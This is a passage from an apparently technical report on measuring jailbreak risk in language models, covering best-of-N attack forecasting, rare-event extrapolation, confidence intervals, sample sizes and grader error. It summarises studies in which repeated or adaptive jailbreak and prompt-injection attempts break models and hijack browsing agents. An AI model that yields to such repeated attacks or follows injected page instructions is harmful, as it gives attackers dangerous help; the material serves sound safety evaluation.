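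The ranking of two attacks can also change with the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One added text written by a trained model to the request, and the other randomly scrambled letters and capitals. The trained attack succeeded more often on a single try, but the random one had overtaken it by the fifteenth try.

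A tester therefore has to choose k to match a particular attacker. If a service suspends accounts after 20 refusals, the any-of-20 rate describes what an attacker can achieve with one account. Someone running an open-weight model at home faces no such limit, and 10,000 tries may cost little. A tester who has stored n answers per request can report the rate at every k up to n at no extra cost, which is much more informative than one figure. For k above n, the tester needs a forecast.

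### Forecasting more tries than the tester can afford

The obvious forecast puts each request's observed success rate into the any-of-k formula. If a request succeeded twice in 100 tries, the tester uses p = 2%. But requests that never succeeded get p = 0, so the forecast gives them no chance of succeeding even in a million tries, though some may have a one-in-500 chance on each try.

Feng and colleagues deal with this by estimating how the chance of success varies across requests. They first try every request n times and count the successes. They then fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, alpha and beta, by finding the values that make the observed counts most probable. If a request has no successes in 100 tries, they treat its chance of success as probably low and use the results for the other requests to help estimate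 how low.

For large numbers of tries, alpha determines how quickly the remaining requests fall. When alpha is small, many requests have chances very close to zero and hold out for a long time. The method that usually forecast best starts from the measured any-of-n rate:

forecast any-of-N rate = 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n ÷ N)^alpha

Suppose 75% of requests are broken within 100 tries and alpha is 0.4. Going to 1,000 tries multiplies the unbroken share by (100 ÷ 1,000)^0.4, or about 0.40. That share should therefore shrink from 25% to about 10%, so the forecast is that about 90% of requests will be broken within 1,000 tries.

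To check such forecasts against true rates, Feng and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and tested them with every combination of three attacks, two models and two graders. Each of the 12 combinations used 10,000 attempts per request, or 1.59 million attempts. They then forecast the any-of-1,000 rate from only 100 attempts per request. Their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In the hardest case, where the true rate was 88.6%, their method gave 82.5% and the obvious method gave 67.0%.

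The same approach can estimate how many tries an attacker needs to break a chosen share of the requests. Based on 200 tries per request, the forecasts for reaching 95% were 466, 382 and 197 tries for three combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, and longer ones are much more sensitive to alpha. In the example above, reaching 95% would take about 5,600 tries if alpha is 0.4 but about 21,000 if it is 0.3.

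The beta curve is an assumption, and it passed a statistical check in only 9 of the 12 combinations. The forecasts also tended to be too low, which is dangerous in a safety test because it understates the risk. The basic method implies that every request will eventually succeed if it is tried enough times, but a filter might block some requests every time, and the rate would then level off below 100%. Feng and colleagues offer a version with an extra term for such requests, but 100 failed tries can't distinguish a request with no chance of success from one with a chance of one in 10,000. They also warn that alpha and beta apply only to the chosen requests and attack, so a tester who changes either has to fit them again.

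### Whether the hardest requests hold out

When the number of tries, k, is large, the result depends on the requests that are hardest to break. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out two ways the share of requests still unbroken can shrink as k grows.

If some requests have an arbitrarily small chance of being broken on each try, the unbroken share after k tries shrinks polynomially, in proportion to 1 ÷ k^ν, where ν is a constant. With ν = 0.5, an attacker needs 100 times as many tries to cut the unbroken share to a tenth. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of being broken on each try, the share also shrinks by a constant factor with every try, which is exponential decay. With a minimum chance of 1%, at most 37% of requests survive 100 tries and at most 0.004% survive 1,000. "Exponential growth" in attack success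 refers to this exponential decay in the unbroken share, since the success rate can't exceed 100%.

In their experiments, success without an attack followed the polynomial pattern. Adding attack text to the prompt produced the exponential pattern in a weak model, Llama 3.2 3B, but the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed roughly polynomial. Their explanation is that a strong enough attack gives every request some minimum chance of success, while a better-defended model still has some requests for which that chance is close to zero. If that is right, a tester can tell from the shape of the curve whether an attack has weakened the model's defences on every request.

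*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation for the exponential pattern, based on the limited number of requests in any real test. After enough tries, only the hardest request has not been jailbroken, and its chance of holding out shrinks exponentially with further tries, whatever the model is like. Biroli ran 10,000 random variants of each of 400 requests and then looked at random subsets of the requests. The exponential stretch began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

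Biroli also found no fixed polynomial law before that point. The exponent ν rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many tries would break about a fifth of the requests still unbroken, while with an exponent of 2 they would break 99%. A forecast that extends a fixed exponent from a small test will therefore underestimate success, which may be why Feng and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

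Biroli's own model replaces the beta curve with one that lets the exponent vary. Fitted on 100 variants per request, it forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variants to within a factor of about 1.2 on two small Qwen models. The beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and 1.9 on the other. Switching graders changed the fitted values a lot, but the forecasts stayed accurate with each grader.

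The disagreement with Halder and colleagues is still unresolved. Biroli tested random changes to the prompt on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the theory doesn't cover the optimised attacks that produced Halder and colleagues' exponential pattern. Repeating those attacks on much larger sets of requests would help settle the disagreement. Until then, a tester who sees the success rate rise quickly towards 100% on a few hundred requests shouldn't assume that it would rise as quickly on harder ones.

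### Forecasting across millions of different queries

So far the attacker has been retrying a fixed list of requests, but a developer about to release a model also has to consider the huge number of different queries users will send. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly find none.

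Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest chance of a harmful answer among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose chance exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once.

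The aggregate risk is an any-of-n rate in which each query has its own probability p of an unsafe response. To calculate it, the tester multiplies the chances that each query stays safe and subtracts the product from 1. The aggregate risk can be high even if every query looks safe on its own. For example, if each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of an unsafe response, the aggregate risk is 63%.

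The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It has four steps.

1. Measure the chance of a harmful answer, p, for each of perhaps 1,000 test queries. Tiny chances count, so one refusal per query is not enough.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
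3. Plot those scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, where the highest of 1,000 is a one-in-1,000 query, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back into chances.

Suppose the one-in-100 query has a chance of 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 query has a chance of 10^−4. The second query is ten times rarer, and the size of the exponent is a third smaller, 4 instead of 6. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in rarity reduces the exponent by a third of its current size.

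| How rare the query is | Chance of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

No query the tester has seen has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, but the tester should expect a million queries to include one with about a 1-in-15 chance.

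The straight line is justified only if the distribution of scores has a Gumbel tail and the test is large enough to reach it. Jones and colleagues tested this with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their versions without safety training.

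The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were far larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. That is imprecise, but a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. For aggregate risk, extreme-value forecasts from 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the bell curve. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so an unusual batch of test queries can shift the forecast considerably.

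Measuring a one-in-a-million chance by sampling would take millions of answers per query, so in most of these tests Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword indicating a harmful answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's chance of producing such an answer would exceed 50%.

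Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure small probabilities without that shortcut. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer to correct for the change. If an answer is 1,000 times more likely in the unsafe version than in the original, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on a commercial product.

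### When real queries differ from the test queries

The main objection to all these forecasts is that they assume the test queries come from the same population as the queries the model will later receive. A forecast can be statistically sound and still badly wrong if users ask about other things or phrase their questions differently.

Small changes in phrasing can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A test using only the original would have missed the problem. But when the researchers measured the risk for a random 30% of the rewordings, they could reliably forecast the worst risk among the other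 70%. A test can therefore handle wide variation in phrasing as long as it includes the same kind of variation as the deployment.

Jones and colleagues accept the objection and partly answer it. Developers can draw test queries from past usage or a small trial release, and the researchers hope that for many risks, past queries will resemble future ones. After release, developers can keep measuring the riskiest queries and update the forecast as new kinds appear. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people may put a more capable model to new uses and that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, but did not test either case.

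*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's method of simulating deployment with realistic prompts becomes imprecise when the behaviour is very rare. Developers may be able to make rare failures easier to forecast by training the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) takes this approach and keeps the extreme-value method fixed, using a small set of tasks to make the forecast and a much larger set to stand in for deployment. Neither paper's approach deals with an attacker who reacts to refusals.

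*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests web-browsing agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to hijack the agent. Across seven models, the original attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks when used once on each. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise each one in response to the agent, the rates rose to between 31% and 95%. Some of that increase comes from having more tries, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of adapting. The single fixed attempt also ranked two of the models in the wrong order for a persistent attacker. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate on that test, 0.49% compared with 2% for Sonnet 5, but its rate rose to 65% under repeated attack, while Sonnet 5's rose to 31%.

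Random sampling can never rule out a harmful answer. In one case reported by Lin and colleagues, the first harmful answer appeared on the 1,431st try. They propose a "jailbreak oracle" that, instead of estimating a rate from samples, searches the tree of possible answers for any harmful one whose likelihood exceeds a chosen threshold. This can find failures that sampling would miss, but the tree has far too many branches to search completely. The oracle also examines one prompt at a time, so testers still have to choose the right prompts. Jones and colleagues warn more generally that a search for failures may find harmful answers too rare ever to occur in use, or may look in the wrong place and find nothing.

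A developer can therefore use a forecast to estimate harm from ordinary users, if the test queries come from real use and the forecast extends only a few orders of magnitude beyond the data. For determined attackers, the more relevant measure is the any-of-k rate achieved by people or programs that adapt their attacks as they go, reported with k and the time allowed.

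## How many prompts and repetitions a test needs

After choosing a measure, a tester must decide how many requests to write and how many times to try each one. A few hundred tries are enough to detect a weakness that shows up 1% of the time, but comparing two models that rarely fail can take thousands.

### The error in a measured rate

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests, with one try each. Another 100 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For a measured rate p from n independent tries:

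standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a measured success rate of 20% over 100 requests, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that rate, so it runs from about 12% to 28%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many requests.

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation fails when there are few successes. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, p and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the test proved the model safe.

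*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The interval does much worse when the true rate is low. At a true rate of 1%, a test of 100 requests has a 37% chance of no successes, in which case the interval misses the true rate. With 300 requests, it still misses about 20% of the time.

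The Wilson interval largely fixes this. It contains every possible true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of the measured rate. If none of the n requests succeeds, the condition is p ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), which simplifies to p ≤ 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84). For 100 requests, the upper limit is 3.7%.

| Successes | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
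|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 3 of 20 | −0.6% to 30.6% | 5.2% to 36.0% |
| 5 of 20 | 6.0% to 44.0% | 11.2% to 46.9% |
| 20 of 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% |

The two runs of the invented test at the start of this report gave results of 3 and 5 out of 20. Their Wilson intervals overlap so much that the change from 15% to 25% is not meaningful evidence of a real difference.

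*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared many methods on simulated tests with fewer than 100 cases and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes/no rate. Both papers found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small tests. The bootstrap estimates error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test's results. If all 100 results are refusals, every new sample contains only refusals, and the interval is again 0% to 0%.

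### Adding requests or repeating them

The formula for the standard error needs independent results, and ten answers to one request aren't independent, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, therefore has two parts. The "between" part measures how much the chance of success differs from one request to another. The "within" part measures the randomness of the answers to a single request. For n requests tried k times each:

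standard error = √((between + within ÷ k) ÷ n)

Take 100 requests, of which 20 succeed half the time and 80 never succeed. The average success rate is 10%. The between part is the average squared distance from that 10%:

0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.04

The within part is the average of p × (1 − p) over the requests:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.05

| Tries per request | Answers | Standard error |
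|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.0 points |

Repetition reduces only the within-request variation, so no amount of it brings the error below 2.0 points. A tester who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would calculate an error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000), or 0.95 points, less than half the real error. Trying 200 different requests once each would have been just as precise as collecting these 1,000 answers.

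To avoid the mistake, the tester can average the results for each request, then divide the standard deviation of the 100 averages by √100. This gives the correct standard error without splitting the variance.

Published results often leave out numbers that readers need to analyze them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But readers can't calculate the share of harmful answers, because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

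The limit of 2.0 points applies if the tester wants to generalize to similar requests. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarizes a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed set, the between part drops out, and ten tries per request give an error of √(0.05 ÷ 1,000), or 0.7 points. The figure of 0.95 is therefore wrong for both purposes. A safety claim usually needs the larger error, because real attackers won't stick to the tester's list.

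How much repetition helps depends on how the successes are distributed across requests. In the previous section's example, 100 requests got ten tries each, and 50 of the 1,000 answers were harmful. If five requests always succeed and the rest never do, the within-request variance is zero, and the standard error is 2.2 points with either one try or ten. If 50 requests each succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do, ten tries reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 0.8. A pilot of about 30 requests can show which case applies, but it needs several tries per request, perhaps five, because a single try can't separate the variance within requests from the variance between them.

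Cost matters too, because a new request may need hours of an expert's time while another answer costs very little. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of tries per request is:

k = √((within ÷ between) × (cost of a new request ÷ cost of one more answer))

Suppose adding a new request costs as much as generating and grading 20 answers. In the example with 20 weak requests, k = √((0.05 ÷ 0.04) × 20) = 5. The next table shows the cost of getting a 95% interval of about ±5 points.

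| Tries per request | Requests needed | Total answers | Total cost, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 139 | 2,919 |
| 5 | 77 | 385 | 1,925 |
| 10 | 70 | 700 | 2,100 |
| 20 | 66 | 1,320 | 2,640 |

If new requests take no effort to write, it is best to try each one once. If they take a lot of effort, a few repetitions are worthwhile, but going from 10 to 20 tries per request saves only four requests. After that, a tester who needs more precision has to write more requests. Larsen recommends taking one to ten answers per request, depending on temperature, but this is meant to label each request correctly and doesn't limit the error in the overall rate.

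This calculation leaves out the any-of-10 rate, which by definition requires ten tries per request. In the example, that rate is about 20%, with a standard error of 4 points, because each request now contributes a single yes or no. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the rise in measured success came from moving to a moderate number of answers, and concluded that this is often enough to reveal most harmful behaviour seen in practice. That may hold for casual misuse, but it is a poor guide to an attacker who can keep trying, given how far Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose over 10,000 tries in the experiment described earlier.

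Requests can also resemble one another. Testers often write them from templates, so that a model which refuses one refuses its relatives. Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of requests in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose a tester writes 500 requests in 20 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the 500 requests provide about as much information as 147 independent ones. Rewording old requests is an easy way to enlarge a test, but it adds much less information than writing the same number of independent requests.

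### When no attempt succeeds

The chance that n independent tries all fail is, as before, (1 − p)^n, where p is the true success rate. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with n failed tries, the tester sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which is called the rule of three. After 100 failed tries, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3%. The Wilson limit for the same result was 3.7% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

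The same equation gives 299 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success when the success rate is 1%, and many more when the rate is lower.

| True success rate | Tries needed | Chance that 520 tries all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% |

AdvBench is a widely used public collection of 520 harmful prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. That result is useful evidence against a failure rate of one in a hundred, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in ten thousand.

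Kaur also measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind, which depends on how much more likely an acceptable model is to produce it than an unacceptable one. Suppose an unacceptable model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%. The chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure is 5% for the unacceptable model and 22% for the acceptable one. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by about 4.5. Multiplying them by ten takes a clean run on 458 prompts. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run on all 520 AdvBench prompts multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

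All these figures hold only if the tries are independent. An expert who sends 300 messages, adapting each one to the previous refusals, can't use the rule of three to claim a rate below 1%. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one try. Independent tries would be separate campaigns by different people who don't share notes. If three such campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 63%.

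A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the attackers are good. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign shifts the odds toward acceptable by a factor of nine. If unacceptable models fail on 0.1% of fixed prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, testers would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much. But testers rarely know how often their campaigns would succeed. Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a model known to be vulnerable, which at least shows whether the procedure can find a weakness.

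When the rate is too low for direct counting, testers can use the rare-event methods in the previous section. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, which studies overlong and repetitive answers, first takes 200 samples to check whether the behaviour is common enough to estimate without the more elaborate steps. The same order makes sense for jailbreak tests.

### Telling two models apart

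Comparing two rates is harder than measuring one, because both have errors. The tester first picks the smallest difference worth detecting. Power is the chance that the test will detect a difference of that size if it exists, and 80% is the usual target. The tester also accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For two models with true rates p₁ and p₂, each tested on its own independent requests:

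tries per model ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 5% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,500 tries per model.

| Rates to tell apart | Tries per model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 5% and 3% | about 1,500 |
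| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,670 |
| 5% and 4% | about 6,700 |

*Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents leak private information, reported that it could reliably detect differences as small as 11.7 points with 117 cases per group, but only 17.2 points or more with 50. Most jailbreak papers don't give such figures. Kaur calculated the statistical power of eight public test collections with 250 to 2,100 items each. Their chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% to 59%. Two of the eight don't measure harmful answers, so these results don't rank the collections, but a developer who claims to have halved a 1% failure rate will need a much larger test than any of them.

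Testers can compare two models more precisely by sending both the same requests. A request that is hard to jailbreak on one model is often hard on the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their jailbreak rates. For example, a developer who changes a safeguard could run the same 200 requests before and after the change, with one try each.

| | Succeeds after the change | Fails after the change |
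|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 14 | 16 |
| Failed before | 4 | 166 |

A developer ran the same 200 requests before and after adding a safeguard, and the attack success rate fell from 15% to 9%. If the developer had used a different 200 requests each time, the standard error of that 6-point drop would be 3.2 points, and chance could plausibly explain it. With the same requests, the developer can look at the 20 whose result changed, 16 of them for the better. If the safeguard made no difference, each of the 20 would be equally likely to change either way, and 20 coin tosses split 16 to 4 or more unevenly only 1.2% of the time.

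This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which *PACE* (2026), a security paper on AI agents, specifies for its paired comparisons. Arawjo recommends a slightly less cautious version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives 0.7% here. For the size of the improvement, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which runs from 1.5 to 10.4 points in this example. The developer should report this interval as well as the test, because the true improvement could plausibly be much smaller than the observed 6 points.

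Pairing also makes repetition more valuable. In the earlier example of 100 requests, 20 succeed half the time. If a new version of the model lowers the chance for those 20 from 50% to 40%, the overall rate falls from 10% to 8%.

| Tries per request | Standard error, different requests | Standard error, same requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 50 | 2.6 points | 0.6 points |

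When two tests use the same requests and try each one 50 times, a 2-point improvement is more than three standard errors, because most of the variation between requests cancels out and repetition reduces what is left. No amount of repetition could reliably reveal that improvement if the tests used different requests.

Across many tests of correct answers, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons the randomness in repeated answers to the same question was usually larger than the remaining variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing results by question or averaging over repeated answers. Either technique alone reduced this to 8 points, and the two together reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang had no data on jailbreaks, and in one test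 at a low temperature the variation between questions was larger. A tester should therefore check which is larger in a pilot before running 50 repetitions.

### Testing many attacks at once

If a tester compares 20 new attacks with an old one and none is really different, each comparison still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The number of comparisons also grows faster than people expect. In Arawjo's example, eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs.

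The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 attacks must meet a 0.25% threshold. This nearly doubles the number of tries needed for 80% power. Holm's version, which *PACE* specifies, applies that threshold only to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others. It protects equally well against false alarms and misses fewer real differences.

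When all the attacks use the same requests, their results tend to be correlated, so both corrections are stricter than they need to be. Arawjo instead recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation, but only for tests with at least 30 cases.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, that no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary if the tester estimates all the rates together in one hierarchical model. Such a model treats the attacks as members of a family and pulls extreme results towards the family's average, which reduces the advantage an attack gets from a few lucky tries. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee any particular limit on the chance of a false alarm, and the result depends on how well the model describes the family. A tester who has to defend the claim that one attack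 beats another is safer with an explicit correction.

Whatever the method, the top-scoring attack's measured success rate will tend to be too high, as the earlier example of 200 equally good attacks showed, so the tester should measure it again on new requests. FAR.AI's staged design also gives promising attacks more tries. Each attack should get the same number of attempts, arranged in the same way, because Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing only the number and arrangement.

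### Stopping at the first success

Red-teamers who only want to find a weakness can stop once an attack works, but stopping there inflates the measured success rate. Suppose an attack works on 10% of tries and the tester stops at the first success. One time in ten, the first try succeeds and the tester records 100%. If the first success comes on the second try, the tester records 50%. Averaged over many such tests, the recorded rate is about 26% instead of 10%.

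The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of tries in advance. Alternatively, the tester can fix the number of successes, r, at two or more, keep trying until the r-th success, and estimate the rate as (r − 1) ÷ (N − 1), where N is the total number of tries. If the third success comes on the 21st try, the estimate is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%.

Stopping after a request's first success doesn't change the any-of-k rate, because further tries can't change that request's result. Requests that haven't yet succeeded must still get all k tries. In the example with 20 weak requests, the tester would need about 840 answers instead of 1,000 to measure the any-of-10 rate. The first try on each request still gives an unbiased one-shot rate, though with the larger error of a single try. The tester can no longer measure the all-of-10 rate and loses much of the information about how reliable each success is.

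Comparisons have a similar problem. If a tester checks for a significant difference after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as one appears, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. A tester who wants to be able to stop early should plan the checks beforehand and use a stricter significance threshold at each one.

### Where the statistical guidance disagrees

Much of the current advice builds on a 2024 paper by Evan Miller, who urged people testing language models to report standard errors, account for related questions, and compare models on the same questions. Later authors mostly accept those aims but disagree about the methods, especially for small tests.

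Wang accepts the usual bell-curve approximation above about 100 questions, while Bowyer and colleagues recommend at least a few hundred. Neither threshold is safe for rare jailbreaks, as the 20% miss rate with 300 requests shows, because the number of successes matters as much as the number of requests. Wilson intervals take one line of code, so there is little reason to use the approximation for a single rate.

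For a single rate, Kaur prefers the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide. The choice hardly affects a safety claim, since both methods give an upper limit of 5.4% for one success in 100. Researchers disagree more about paired yes/no results. Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian method, which combines the data with an explicit starting assumption. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price method was much faster than the Bayesian one and more reliable in the worst cases, and the Bayesian method performed worse once there were more than about 125 cases.

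Luettgau and colleagues argue that even error bars and standard tests are inadequate when data are scarce. For tests with fewer than 20 results per group, they recommend hierarchical models, which pull each group's estimate toward the average. Suppose a tester tries 20 requests in each of several domains, and the average success rate is 10%. A simple version of the method adds ten imaginary tries with one success to each domain. A domain with no successes then gets an estimate of 1 ÷ 30, or 3.3%, instead of zero, and a domain with six successes gets 7 ÷ 30, or 23%, instead of 30%. In a full hierarchical model, the strength of the pull is estimated from the data.

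The adjusted estimates are usually more accurate on average, but they make the domain with the worst result look safer than the raw counts do. If the model really is weak in that domain, the adjustment hides part of the problem. A safety report should therefore show the raw counts next to the adjusted figures.

Luettgau and colleagues' evidence for wider intervals is also weaker than it looks, because they compare their 95% intervals with bars of one standard error, which would normally cover only about 68%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 47% score on 1,257 coding questions, their interval is 44% to 49%, no wider than the usual 95% interval of 44% to 50%. They also treat two models as equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other, which is risky in small tests. Two successes in 10 give a Wilson interval of 6% to 51%, which contains the 8% to 12% from 100 successes in 1,000, yet the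 first model could be several times weaker than the second.

NIST tested similar hierarchical models on results from 22 language models and found that they often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies the approach to repeated tries on a single system, and also uses it to estimate how much results vary between prompt templates when the tester can run only a few tries. Hierarchical models are worth using to learn how the chance of success varies in a jailbreak test with a few tries on each of many requests. If the tester only needs the overall success rate, the standard error of the request averages is usually sufficient and easier to check.

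Official guidance leaves most of these choices to the tester. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, was open for comment until March 2026. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK and the US, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. This document recommends several tries per question, a power calculation where possible and a reported measure of uncertainty, but sets no minimum numbers. It explicitly excludes red-teaming and safeguard tests.

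Its advice to tune methods on 70% to 80% of the questions and keep the rest for the final result would still change the number of requests that many jailbreak tests need. A tester with 100 requests would have only 20 to 30 left to measure the attack success rate. If that rate is 10% and each request is tried once, measuring on 25 requests instead of 100 doubles the standard error from 3 percentage points to 6.

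## Grading the answers and correcting for the grader's errors

The calculations so far treated every verdict as correct. Graders count some failed attacks as successes and miss some successful ones, and collecting more answers does not remove these errors. A tester can measure both error rates on a sample of answers that people have labelled, then use them to correct the attack success rate.

### Avoiding a refusal and giving help

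Early jailbreak papers counted an attack as a success if the answer didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, because a model can avoid refusing and still give nothing useful. The method can also count a successful attack as a failure. Under the rules that Timm and colleagues gave their human labellers, an answer that opens with "Sorry" is still a success if it goes on to give actionable instructions, while one that opens with "Sure, here's how" is a failure if the rest is harmless. Real help with a different harmful task is also a failure, because the attacker didn't get what they asked for.

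The attack success rate (ASR) is much higher when it counts all non-refusals than when it counts only compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models label the same 900 answers as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Depending on the grader, 38% to 61% of the answers were non-refusals, but only 1.0% to 24.8% were compliance. For every grader, counting non-refusals instead of compliance would have more than doubled the ASR. The gap was largest for attacks that disguised the request in an encoding. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's reference grader, marked 99 of 100 answers to these attacks as non-refusals and none as compliance.

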